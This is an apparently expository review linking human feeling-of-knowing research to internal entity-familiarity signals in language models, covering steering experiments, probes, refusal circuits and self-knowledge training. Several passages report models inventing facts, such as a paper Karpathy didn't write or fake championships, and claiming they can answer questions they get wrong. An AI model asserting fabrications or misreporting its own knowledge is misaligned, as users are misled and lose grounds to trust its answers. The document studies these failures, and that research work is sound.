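Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the last two explanations. They proposed that a familiar question prompts people to search their memory, and that whatever they find can strengthen the feeling. If the question is unfamiliar, people barely search, so it matters little how much they might have found. This would explain why the Israelis did not have the same illusion about the College of William and Mary. Another group, asked which state that college is in, offered no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know.

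To test the idea, the researchers wrote sets of four questions. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, and the same for an obscure ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is more familiar, and people can think of more composers than choreographers. Forty students tried to answer such questions, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

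The average estimate was 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. It was also higher for large categories such as composers (45%) than for small ones such as choreographers (38%), and this difference was much greater when the subject was familiar. The effect of category size may seem surprising, because having more candidates makes it harder to settle on the right one. But the questions about large categories were also slightly easier to answer, so part of the effect may reflect real knowledge.

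In a further experiment, the same pattern appeared when students delayed their judgements but not when they made them immediately. This fits the proposed order, in which familiarity affects judgements early and fragments affect them later. It also suggests that the earlier theories partly described different stages of the same search.

### When to stop searching

Nelson and colleagues also timed how long students searched their memory before giving up on a question. Students searched longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing, but not when later tests showed that they knew more. If the feeling controls the search, students who wrongly feel that they don't know an answer can stop searching too early.

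Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, worked out how a person *should* use the feeling to decide when to stop. In their model, remembering is like walking towards a finishing line on a windy day. At each step t, progress z changes by a random amount x, whose average is the strength of the memory, v:

z(t) = z(t − 1) + x(t)

The person recalls the item once z reaches a fixed threshold, which usually happens quickly for a strong memory and may never happen for a very weak one.

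The person can't observe v and has to infer it from the progress so far. Someone with no prior expectation would estimate it as z/t, the average progress per step. Someone who expects most memories to be weak would start with a low estimate and revise it as the search goes on. In the model, this running estimate is the feeling of knowing. The person should continue as long as

P(recall) × value of recalling > expected cost of searching

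For example, if a correct answer is worth 3 cents and the chance of finding it is one in ten, searching is worth 0.3 cents. If each second costs 0.1 cents, a search that would probably take more than three seconds isn't worthwhile. The full calculation is harder, because the chance of success depends on when the person would later give up. Callaway and colleagues solve it by starting at the time limit and working backwards.

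The model predicts that people will recall strong memories faster but take longer to give up when they can't recall them. People soon see that trying to recall a very weak memory is hopeless, but they make enough progress on a stronger one to keep trying.

Earlier studies had found that people search longer when they report a strong feeling of knowing, but they might have reported it because they had searched longer. Callaway and colleagues therefore measured the strength of each memory beforehand. They showed people 40 pictures, each paired with a word, and tested them twice on every pair. In a final round, people could type the word or skip it, and earned more for deciding quickly.

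The 506 people in the analysis behaved as the model predicted. They produced words they had recalled in both earlier tests about a second faster than words they had recalled in neither. When they skipped a word, they took about 0.4 seconds longer if they had recalled it both times. A version of the model that stopped at random times could not reproduce this delay in skipping.

So people's searches are linked to what is in their memory, at least for pairs they have just learned. Nelson and colleagues found no such link for general knowledge, but they had fewer participants and measured knowledge differently. The model does not explain where the feeling comes from, because it is built on the assumption that people can observe their own progress. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) propose adding a similar monitoring stage to language models, but they have not tested it.

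### What an empty search is worth

How likely someone is to recall a fact depends on how long they search, so a failed search is strong evidence against a claim only if it lasted long enough to have had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose a person would recall a certain fact, if it were true, within one second 20% of the time and within ten seconds 90% of the time. If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the search, finding nothing after one second lowers its probability only from 0.5 to 0.44, while finding nothing after ten seconds lowers it to 0.09.

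How long a person must search their memory before concluding that something isn't there depends on how strong the memory would be. Strong memories come to mind quickly, so a person can conclude after a moment's thought that they have never met a president. Weaker memories need a longer search. In Callaway and colleagues' model, people who wrongly give up on a strong memory usually do so early, after a few unlucky steps have made the memory look weak.

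The feeling of knowing predicts whether a person will retrieve or recognise an answer, but it does not by itself show that a claim is false. Someone who draws a blank but has a strong feeling of knowing expects that the answer is in memory and that the search missed it, which is a reason *not* to treat the blank as evidence. A weak feeling doesn't show that a claim is false either. Nelson and colleagues use the example of President Reagan's telephone number, which most people would feel sure they didn't know, even though he had one.

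If people judge how well they know a subject by how familiar it seems, mere exposure can also distort the lack-of-knowledge inference. A person who has just read several headlines about a distant war may feel well informed, overestimate r, and wrongly deny that a battle took place. None of these experiments tested whether people go on to deny true claims, because they asked people whether they knew an answer, not whether a claim was false.

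## Signals inside a model that separate familiar from unfamiliar names

People often judge whether they know something by how familiar the question seems. A language model might do something similar when a question contains a name. A name that appeared thousands of times in training may produce different activity inside the model from one that never appeared, even though the weights contain no explicit record of missing facts. Entity familiarity is an internal signal of whether a model recognises a name, which is different from knowing a given fact about the person or thing named.

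A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the last token of "LeBron James" can therefore hold information about the whole name, and many researchers look there for signals of whether the name is familiar.

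### Finding a direction for "unknown"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

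These labels are rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can correctly guess a fact about a player who never appeared in its training data, or have learned a lot about a player but not the facts in the test. Discarding the middle group also makes the other two easier to tell apart.

The next step was to find out what differed inside the model. Individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret, because each usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

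x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each a is the activation of one dictionary item, or latent. An activation of zero means that the item is absent. Training looks for a dictionary that makes the following sum small:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting latents often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

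Ferrando and colleagues gave every latent a separation score. For detecting unknown names, the score is the share of unknown names on which the latent is active minus the share of known names on which it is active:

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

A latent active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find latents that worked for every kind of name, the researchers ranked them by their worst score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens. Scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four kinds of name were also in the middle layers.

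In the smaller Gemma model, the best latent for known names was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best one for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Changing "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Joordan" switched the activity from the first latent to the second. On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the latents for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often. These songs are real, so the signal doesn't just detect made-up names.

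### Turning the signal up and down

A latent that is active on unknown names might have no effect on what the model does. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's vector while it processes a question:

new x = x + αd

Researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2, which sometimes declines to answer because it lacks information, by adding the "known" or "unknown" direction. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could produce hallucinations. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model declined to answer without steering but invented an answer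 with it.

The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, yet their directions also changed the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. On this account, a model learns to recognise names because that helps it predict text, and later learns to decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name.

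The "unknown" direction also affected how the model looked up facts. When a model completes a sentence about a film, early attention heads gather the words of the title at its last token. Later heads fetch facts from that token, such as the director, and carry them to the point where the answer appears. These later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even when the name was well known, and steering with the "known" direction increased it.

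If this is how the model normally works, failing to recognise a name both indicates that expected recall, r, is low and lowers it further, because the model draws less on what it has stored. An unusual spelling of a familiar name might then prevent the model from recalling facts it could otherwise supply.

But the steering vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector at that point, and adding a vector that large could cause behaviour that the latent never causes in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by measuring how active the latent was on a real question about an unknown name, then setting it to that value while the model processed a similar real question about a known name. If the latent normally causes abstention, this should make the model abstain about as often as it does for unknown names.

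Che and Li reproduced the strong effect of steering, but exchanging the latent's natural values between known and unknown names transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. Abstention rose only when they pushed the latent beyond its usual range. In another test, the model was less accurate when they used a rare alias for something instead of its common name. Setting the "known" latent to its value for the common name did not restore the lost accuracy. The same method detected an effect for a separate direction linked to refusals, so it is not simply too weak to find anything.

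Che and Li also represented familiarity as the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama, copying this value from unknown to known names reproduced much of the difference in abstention, but copying it from known to unknown names removed little of that difference. In Gemma, the pattern was roughly reversed.

The result from altering the weights is harder to dismiss, because removing a direction doesn't push it beyond its usual range. But that change affected every layer, so it may also have disturbed other things. The signal for unknown names is real, and researchers can use it to control refusals, but the two published latents are probably at most a small part of what makes Gemma abstain.

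### A refusal that recognition switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model out of 30 million features, which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated or suppressed others. These traces are hypotheses about the real model, so they tested them by changing features in the model itself.

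When Haiku was continuing text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A sport normally follows such words, and the model had no information about Batkin, so it could only guess. When a user asked the chat version which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch them on, so the model declines by default. Features for unknown names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, further activate the "can't answer" features. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

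This is one way a model can register that nothing is stored about a name without detecting an absence. The "can't answer" features are a little like the neurons for absent cats that Mazor thought a brain was unlikely to have, and the features that suppress them distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The model abstains by default, which is different from treating whatever isn't recorded as false.

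Changing the features mostly had the predicted effects. Boosting the "known" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes also generally had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are ones where it succeeded.

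The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on Lindsey's study, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

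Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. So the model seems to have hallucinated because recognising the name suppressed the refusal it should have given when it lacked the fact. This is a single example, but it resembles the illusion of knowing that Koriat and Levy-Sadot found when they asked Israelis about Yale.

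### Recognition without abstention

A model can also have a clear familiarity signal and still hardly ever abstain. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the study used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that sounded Polish. Each prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what the name referred to.

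Brzezinka measured the models' activity at the end of the question, before they produced any answer. The idea was that a familiar name would concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the layer's activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and one measure of concentration is

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, a term from physics. The IPR is 1 if only one neuron is active, and 0.01 if 100 neurons are equally active and the rest are silent. Brzezinka also used the entropy of each neuron's share of the activity, which is higher when activity is more spread out.

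The better of these two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and model. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random famous name above a random invented one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's vectors, reached 0.99 to 1.00.

The unusual spelling of invented names can't explain most of the signal, because it separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, at 0.96 to 1.00. Spelling may explain some of it, since the signal also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably knew next to nothing about either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists an even cruder clue, the length of the vector that represents a name before the first layer processes it, which is smaller for unknown names.

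For athletes, Brzezinka also checked whether the models' answers were correct. Each model answered five times about each name, and another AI model judged the answers. The table shows how many famous athletes had all five answers pass, first under a strict standard and then under one that allowed harmless omissions.

| Bielik model (billions of weights) | Famous vs invented athletes (probe AUROC) | Fully correct, strict (of 42) | Fully correct, lenient (of 42) |
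|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model had an internal signal that almost perfectly indicated which athletes were famous, yet it could rarely describe one without a mistake. Many mistakes were invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Among the famous athletes, neither the measures of concentration nor the probe reliably separated those the model described correctly from those it got wrong.

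The four models gave 2,520 answers in total, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes. All but three were direct assertions. The exceptions were two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedge.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from abstaining, but Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, abstained when given the same prompts. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and only 7 of the famous ones. Bielik almost never refused, then, probably more because of how its developers trained it to respond than because of its size or the wording of the question.

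Famous and invented names were so easy to tell apart that comparing them couldn't show whether familiarity comes in degrees. In a follow-up with twelve models, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish names, ranging from obscure to very popular on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. In Bielik and another model family adapted to Polish, the familiarity score rose with a name's popularity, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which aren't specialized for Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11, although those models still separated real from invented names.

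Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in one model and from 0.10 to 0.28 in another, which is good evidence that the signal reflects what a model has read. Accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% for the least popular tenth of names to 68% for the most popular tenth in the largest Bielik model. Familiarity therefore partly indicates how much a model knows, although it did not reliably identify mistakes about athletes who were all famous.

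Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, which could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 0.24 to 1.00 and lower it for unknown names from 0.73 to 0.00. As Che and Li's results show, being able to control refusals this way doesn't establish that the model normally relies on the same direction to decide whether to refuse.

### Checking names against the training data

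Famous names are usually common in training data, but few researchers can check this because developers rarely publish those data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used Pythia, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on a public collection called The Pile. They replaced real names with invented ones from similar backgrounds and searched The Pile for a sample of both. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name appeared between zero and two times.

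A linear probe at the last token of a name could predict whether the name was real or invented. For questions about where people were born or died, its AUROC was above 0.90 in models with more than two billion parameters and lower in smaller ones. The probe worked best just before the middle layers, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their signal. Because the invented names were nearly absent from The Pile, this study comes closer than the others to testing whether a name appeared in a model's training data at all. But the researchers searched The Pile for only a sample of the names, and the probe could have learned other differences between real and invented ones.

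The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but say only what they have grounds for. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can say something vaguer, such as "in a region in his country". The Pythia models rarely did this, instead giving specific places for invented people as well as real ones, even though a second probe could predict whether the next completion would be specific or general.

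Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities the models assigned to correct general completions and incorrect specific ones. The smaller models gave higher probability to the general completions, while the larger ones gave higher probability to the specific errors. This isn't surprising, because Pythia models are text predictors that haven't been trained to be helpful assistants. The words "was born in" are usually followed by a place, just as "plays the sport of" was followed by Haiku's guess of pickleball.

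Models that answer users' questions vary widely in how often they abstain. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well a panel of models recognised names, and found that refusals rose as recognition fell. But one group of models never refused and always produced a confident biography.

### When fame is not the problem

If familiarity caused most hallucinations, models should make more mistakes when the wrong answer is a famous name. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that could fit both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description of a major physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity could fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

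Hu and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, although Gemini had helped write the questions. They scored each scientist's fame using the length of their Wikipedia page and its number of views and external links.

The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the others. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, it was 8.2% and 13.5%. Errors were also less common when at least one of the scientists was in the top 1% for fame.

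Models may do better on these questions because they know more about famous people. The decisive fact rules out the wrong scientist, and Einstein is easier to rule out if the model knows a lot about him. Hu and colleagues emphasise learned associations between a person and a prize, institution or field, which can override the decisive fact. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns why fame can help and the second why models still fail.

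In many of the errors, the models could recall the decisive fact when asked directly but did not use it when comparing two scientists. When the researchers asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist, Claude with little reasoning answered both questions correctly for 76.3% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those pairs, which accounted for 60.7% of all its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

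Hu and colleagues' result is evidence against the simpler idea that models hallucinate because they favor the better-known name. It doesn't refute the account of the Karpathy error, because the study measured fame on Wikipedia, not familiarity inside the models, and its questions required a choice between two names, so the models could not abstain.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The closest human counterpart to entity familiarity is cue familiarity, the feeling of knowing that comes from a familiar question. Both respond to the question rather than the answer, which is how Haiku's "known" features could become active for Karpathy even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Both may also affect how much a model or person draws on memory. In Gemma 2, the heads that fetch facts paid less attention to unfamiliar names, and people may similarly cut short their search when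 a question is unfamiliar.

These signals resemble a person's feeling of familiarity only in function. A question can feel familiar to someone because they read its words a few minutes earlier, whereas the signals in these models mostly reflect training that ended long before. People can also report the feeling, but these experiments don't show that a model feels anything, and its reports may not match the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes", and steering changed this only slightly.

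Entity familiarity is good evidence that a model recognises a name, but it does not show whether the model has stored a particular fact about the entity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which describes a detector for invented names, dates and citations, notes that many errors instead assert a false relationship between real things. A signal about names alone would miss these. Ferrando and colleagues found a different latent, active just before the answer, that separated a Gemma model's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This is better than chance but far weaker than the signals for famous and invented names.

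Familiarity with a name also doesn't show whether a model should have stored a particular fact about the person, which an inference from missing knowledge depends on. A model recognises a chemist's name equally well whether the question is about a Nobel Prize or a school swimming medal, but failing to recall the award is good evidence against it only for the Nobel Prize. Even an unfamiliar name can support a denial. If a model has never come across a Polish athlete called Roman Lewandowicz, there is good reason to doubt that he won an Olympic gold medal, since a champion's name would probably be familiar. These inferences depend on how widely people would have reported the event, which a signal about the name doesn't capture.

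An unfamiliar name is even weaker evidence that the person doesn't exist. Gemma-4-12B consistently refused to describe 24 of Brzezinka's 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure but real ones. Someone who took each consistent refusal as a sign that the athlete was invented would therefore be right 46% of the time.

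## How well models predict what they know

Researchers have mostly studied self-knowledge in models by having a model predict whether it will answer a question correctly. A lack-of-knowledge inference needs a slightly different prediction, because its second premise is about expected recall, r. The model has to predict whether it would know something if it were true.

The two questions have the same answer when the fact certainly exists. Australia has a capital, so a model's chance of naming it is simply r, apart from lucky guesses. They come apart when the event may never have happened. If p is the probability that it did, then

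P(model can supply the fact) = p × r

Suppose a user asks in which World Cup final a certain footballer scored. Perhaps one in a hundred players of that standing has done so, and a model would recall such a goal 95 times in 100. The chance that it can name the final is then 0.01 × 0.95, or just under 1%. The user next asks in which year the same player broke an arm as a child. Perhaps one child in ten breaks an arm, but a model would know about it only one time in 100, so the chance that it can name the year is 0.1%. A model that predicts its own success well will give both questions a score near zero. But the lack of a record is strong evidence that the player never scored in a final, and almost no evidence that the player never broke an arm as a child. A low score therefore supports the first premise, that the model has no record, but does not show how large r is.

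### Training a model to predict "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, their chance of answering a question correctly. The paper calls this P(IK), the probability that "I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The model, with a small extra output, then learned to predict the label from the question alone.

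On new trivia questions, the largest model's scores had an AUROC of 0.864, meaning that a random question it could answer had an 86.4% chance of getting a higher score than a random one it couldn't. The scores were also well calibrated. For example, the model could answer about 70% of the questions it scored at 70%. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

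The researchers then tried other tasks, before and after adding some of them to the training.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The models' ability to rank questions partly carried over to new tasks, but their calibration often didn't, and they were mostly underconfident. A score that is reliable for trivia could therefore be a poor estimate of r for another kind of fact.

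P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

Trivia questions have answers, so P(IK) on them comes close to an estimate of r. The experiments don't show what P(IK) would be for a question about something that never happened.

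### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model could predict its own success fairly well just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. Some prompts encourage this by asking about features of the problem rather than the model's memory. For example, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate their chance of success by considering the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and possible ways to fail.

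Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge with two models, A and B, of the same size and design but trained on different texts. They looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The scores therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the gaps were small, at about six points.

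Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a model had no advantage over another model in predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy after the same kind of training. However, the same questions are hard for most models, so a test on all questions can easily miss a little self-knowledge. A test on only the questions where two models differ is more sensitive.

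*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity early in its reasoning did little to improve predictions of which questions it would get right, once question difficulty was taken into account. But this activity still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the *same* question.

A sense of difficulty may still be useful for estimating r, because the facts most models know are usually ones that many people have written about. Similarly, Nelson and colleagues found that what other people could recall predicted a person's success better than that person's own feeling of knowing. The method will fail where a model's knowledge is unusual, for example because its training data end earlier than other models'.

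### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted how much a model knows about a person or thing from the way it processes the name. They gave the model a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and took its vectors at the last token of the name, from three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They averaged these into a single vector z and trained a simple probe:

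score = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe was trained to predict what share of the questions about a name the model answered correctly. The researchers used 3,472 names with about five questions each.

For names not in its training data, the probe's scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. When the researchers trained one model further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The probe therefore measured something about the particular model, in addition to how well known the subjects were.

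This is closer to r than the familiarity signals in Ferrando's and Brzezinka's work, which mainly separate known names from unknown ones. The questions concern real facts, so the target is r averaged over several facts about one subject. But r can vary widely within that average, since a model may know every office a politician held and nothing about the politician's siblings. Averaging over facts of the same kind, such as other goals in finals, would be more useful for judging a missing World Cup goal. SCHOLAR did this crudely when it compared São Paulo with less important cities that it had recorded as ports.

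### A yes-or-no feeling of knowing

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, used a simpler score. They asked a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

J is 1 if the model is certain to reply "yes" and 0 if it is certain to reply "no". Fu and colleagues call J a functional feeling of knowing, but they don't claim that models feel anything. Like P(IK), J is the model's estimate of whether it can answer a question.

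To find where in the network this judgement forms, they corrupted the words naming a question's subject and then restored the original activity one layer at a time. Restoring activity about two thirds of the way through the network recovered the judgement most. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 under six wordings of the prompt. Earlier research had located stored facts about one third of the way through a network.

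Fu and colleagues take the later position as a sign that J is a judgement about knowledge rather than recall itself. They may be right, but the figure for facts comes from a different study, and a "yes" or "no" reply may form in later layers whatever the question.

J also depended on the kind of cues that Koriat thinks people use. The researchers picked out 1,149 trivia questions for which a model had given 16 wrong answers out of 16. Average J was 0.413 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.808 when nearly all of them were the same. In another test, they put short texts in front of 1,460 questions:

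| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| False sentences on the topic | 0.772 | 39.7% |

A user who surrounds a question with plausible but false details can therefore make the model more confident without helping it answer. These results come from a model the researchers had trained to judge its own knowledge, so they don't show whether the model had this sensitivity before that training.

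### When new facts upset self-judgement

Developers often train a finished model further to give it new knowledge. Fu and colleagues did this with seven models and measured the accuracy of the models' answers and the AUROC of J.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
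| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in every model, while AUROC fell in six of the seven. Most of the drops were small, and the two smallest models had started close to chance. Only the 3B model lost nearly all of its ability to predict what it knew.

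A larger test on Qwen2.5-7B gave a worse result. Training the model on the answers to 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection, raised its accuracy on those questions from 0.680 to 0.874 but lowered its AUROC from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The model now judged almost every question to be answerable. On 1,000 other trivia questions, accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.546, so the training damaged old knowledge as well as self-judgement. AUROC on these questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, but it averaged 0.627 across three later runs with somewhat different settings, so the size of the fall depends on how the training is done.

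Fu and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages:

1. **Correct the model's own answers.** The researchers sample 32 replies to each question and change only the wrong part, for example "Charlotte Brontë" to "Jane Austen" in a reply about *Pride and Prejudice*. The model learns only from the words of the answer, which disturbs it less. The researchers save several copies of it along the way.
2. **Train the judgement on every saved copy.** "Can you answer this?" may deserve a "no" from an early copy and a "yes" from a later one. The model therefore can't just memorise one reply per question.
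3. **Reward the judgement and the answer together.** The model reasons briefly, replies "yes" or "no", and then either answers or explains why it can't. A "yes" followed by a correct answer to a question within its knowledge earns 2 points. A justified "no" with a good explanation earns 0.5. A "yes" followed by a wrong answer to a question beyond its knowledge costs 2 points, and a "no" to a question it could have answered costs 1.

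The results on the 1,000 questions outside the training were:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | "Yes" to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.672 | 0.688 | 68% |
| After stage 1 | 0.679 | 0.603 | 60% |
| After stage 2 | 0.699 | 0.770 | 48% |
| After stage 3 | 0.692 | 0.809 | 43% |

On the taught questions, the finished model had an accuracy of 0.961 and an AUROC of 0.817. Stage 2 produced most of the improvement in self-judgement. Even so, the model claimed it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

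An existing method had already reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, though it lowered accuracy to 0.622. The new method's main benefit is that self-judgement can keep up as the model's knowledge changes. When the researchers taught the model new facts in three rounds, the AUROC of self-judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while retraining it each round kept it at about 0.80. But judgement training had no effect on two older LLaMA-2 models, whose AUROC stayed at 0.5.

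### Training on honest self-reports

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answers. Separating the two stops a model from basing its self-report on an answer it has just given. They measured metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge, with a formula from psychology:

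d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer. The false-alarm rate is that share for incorrectly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the claims carry no information about whether the model answers correctly, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate.

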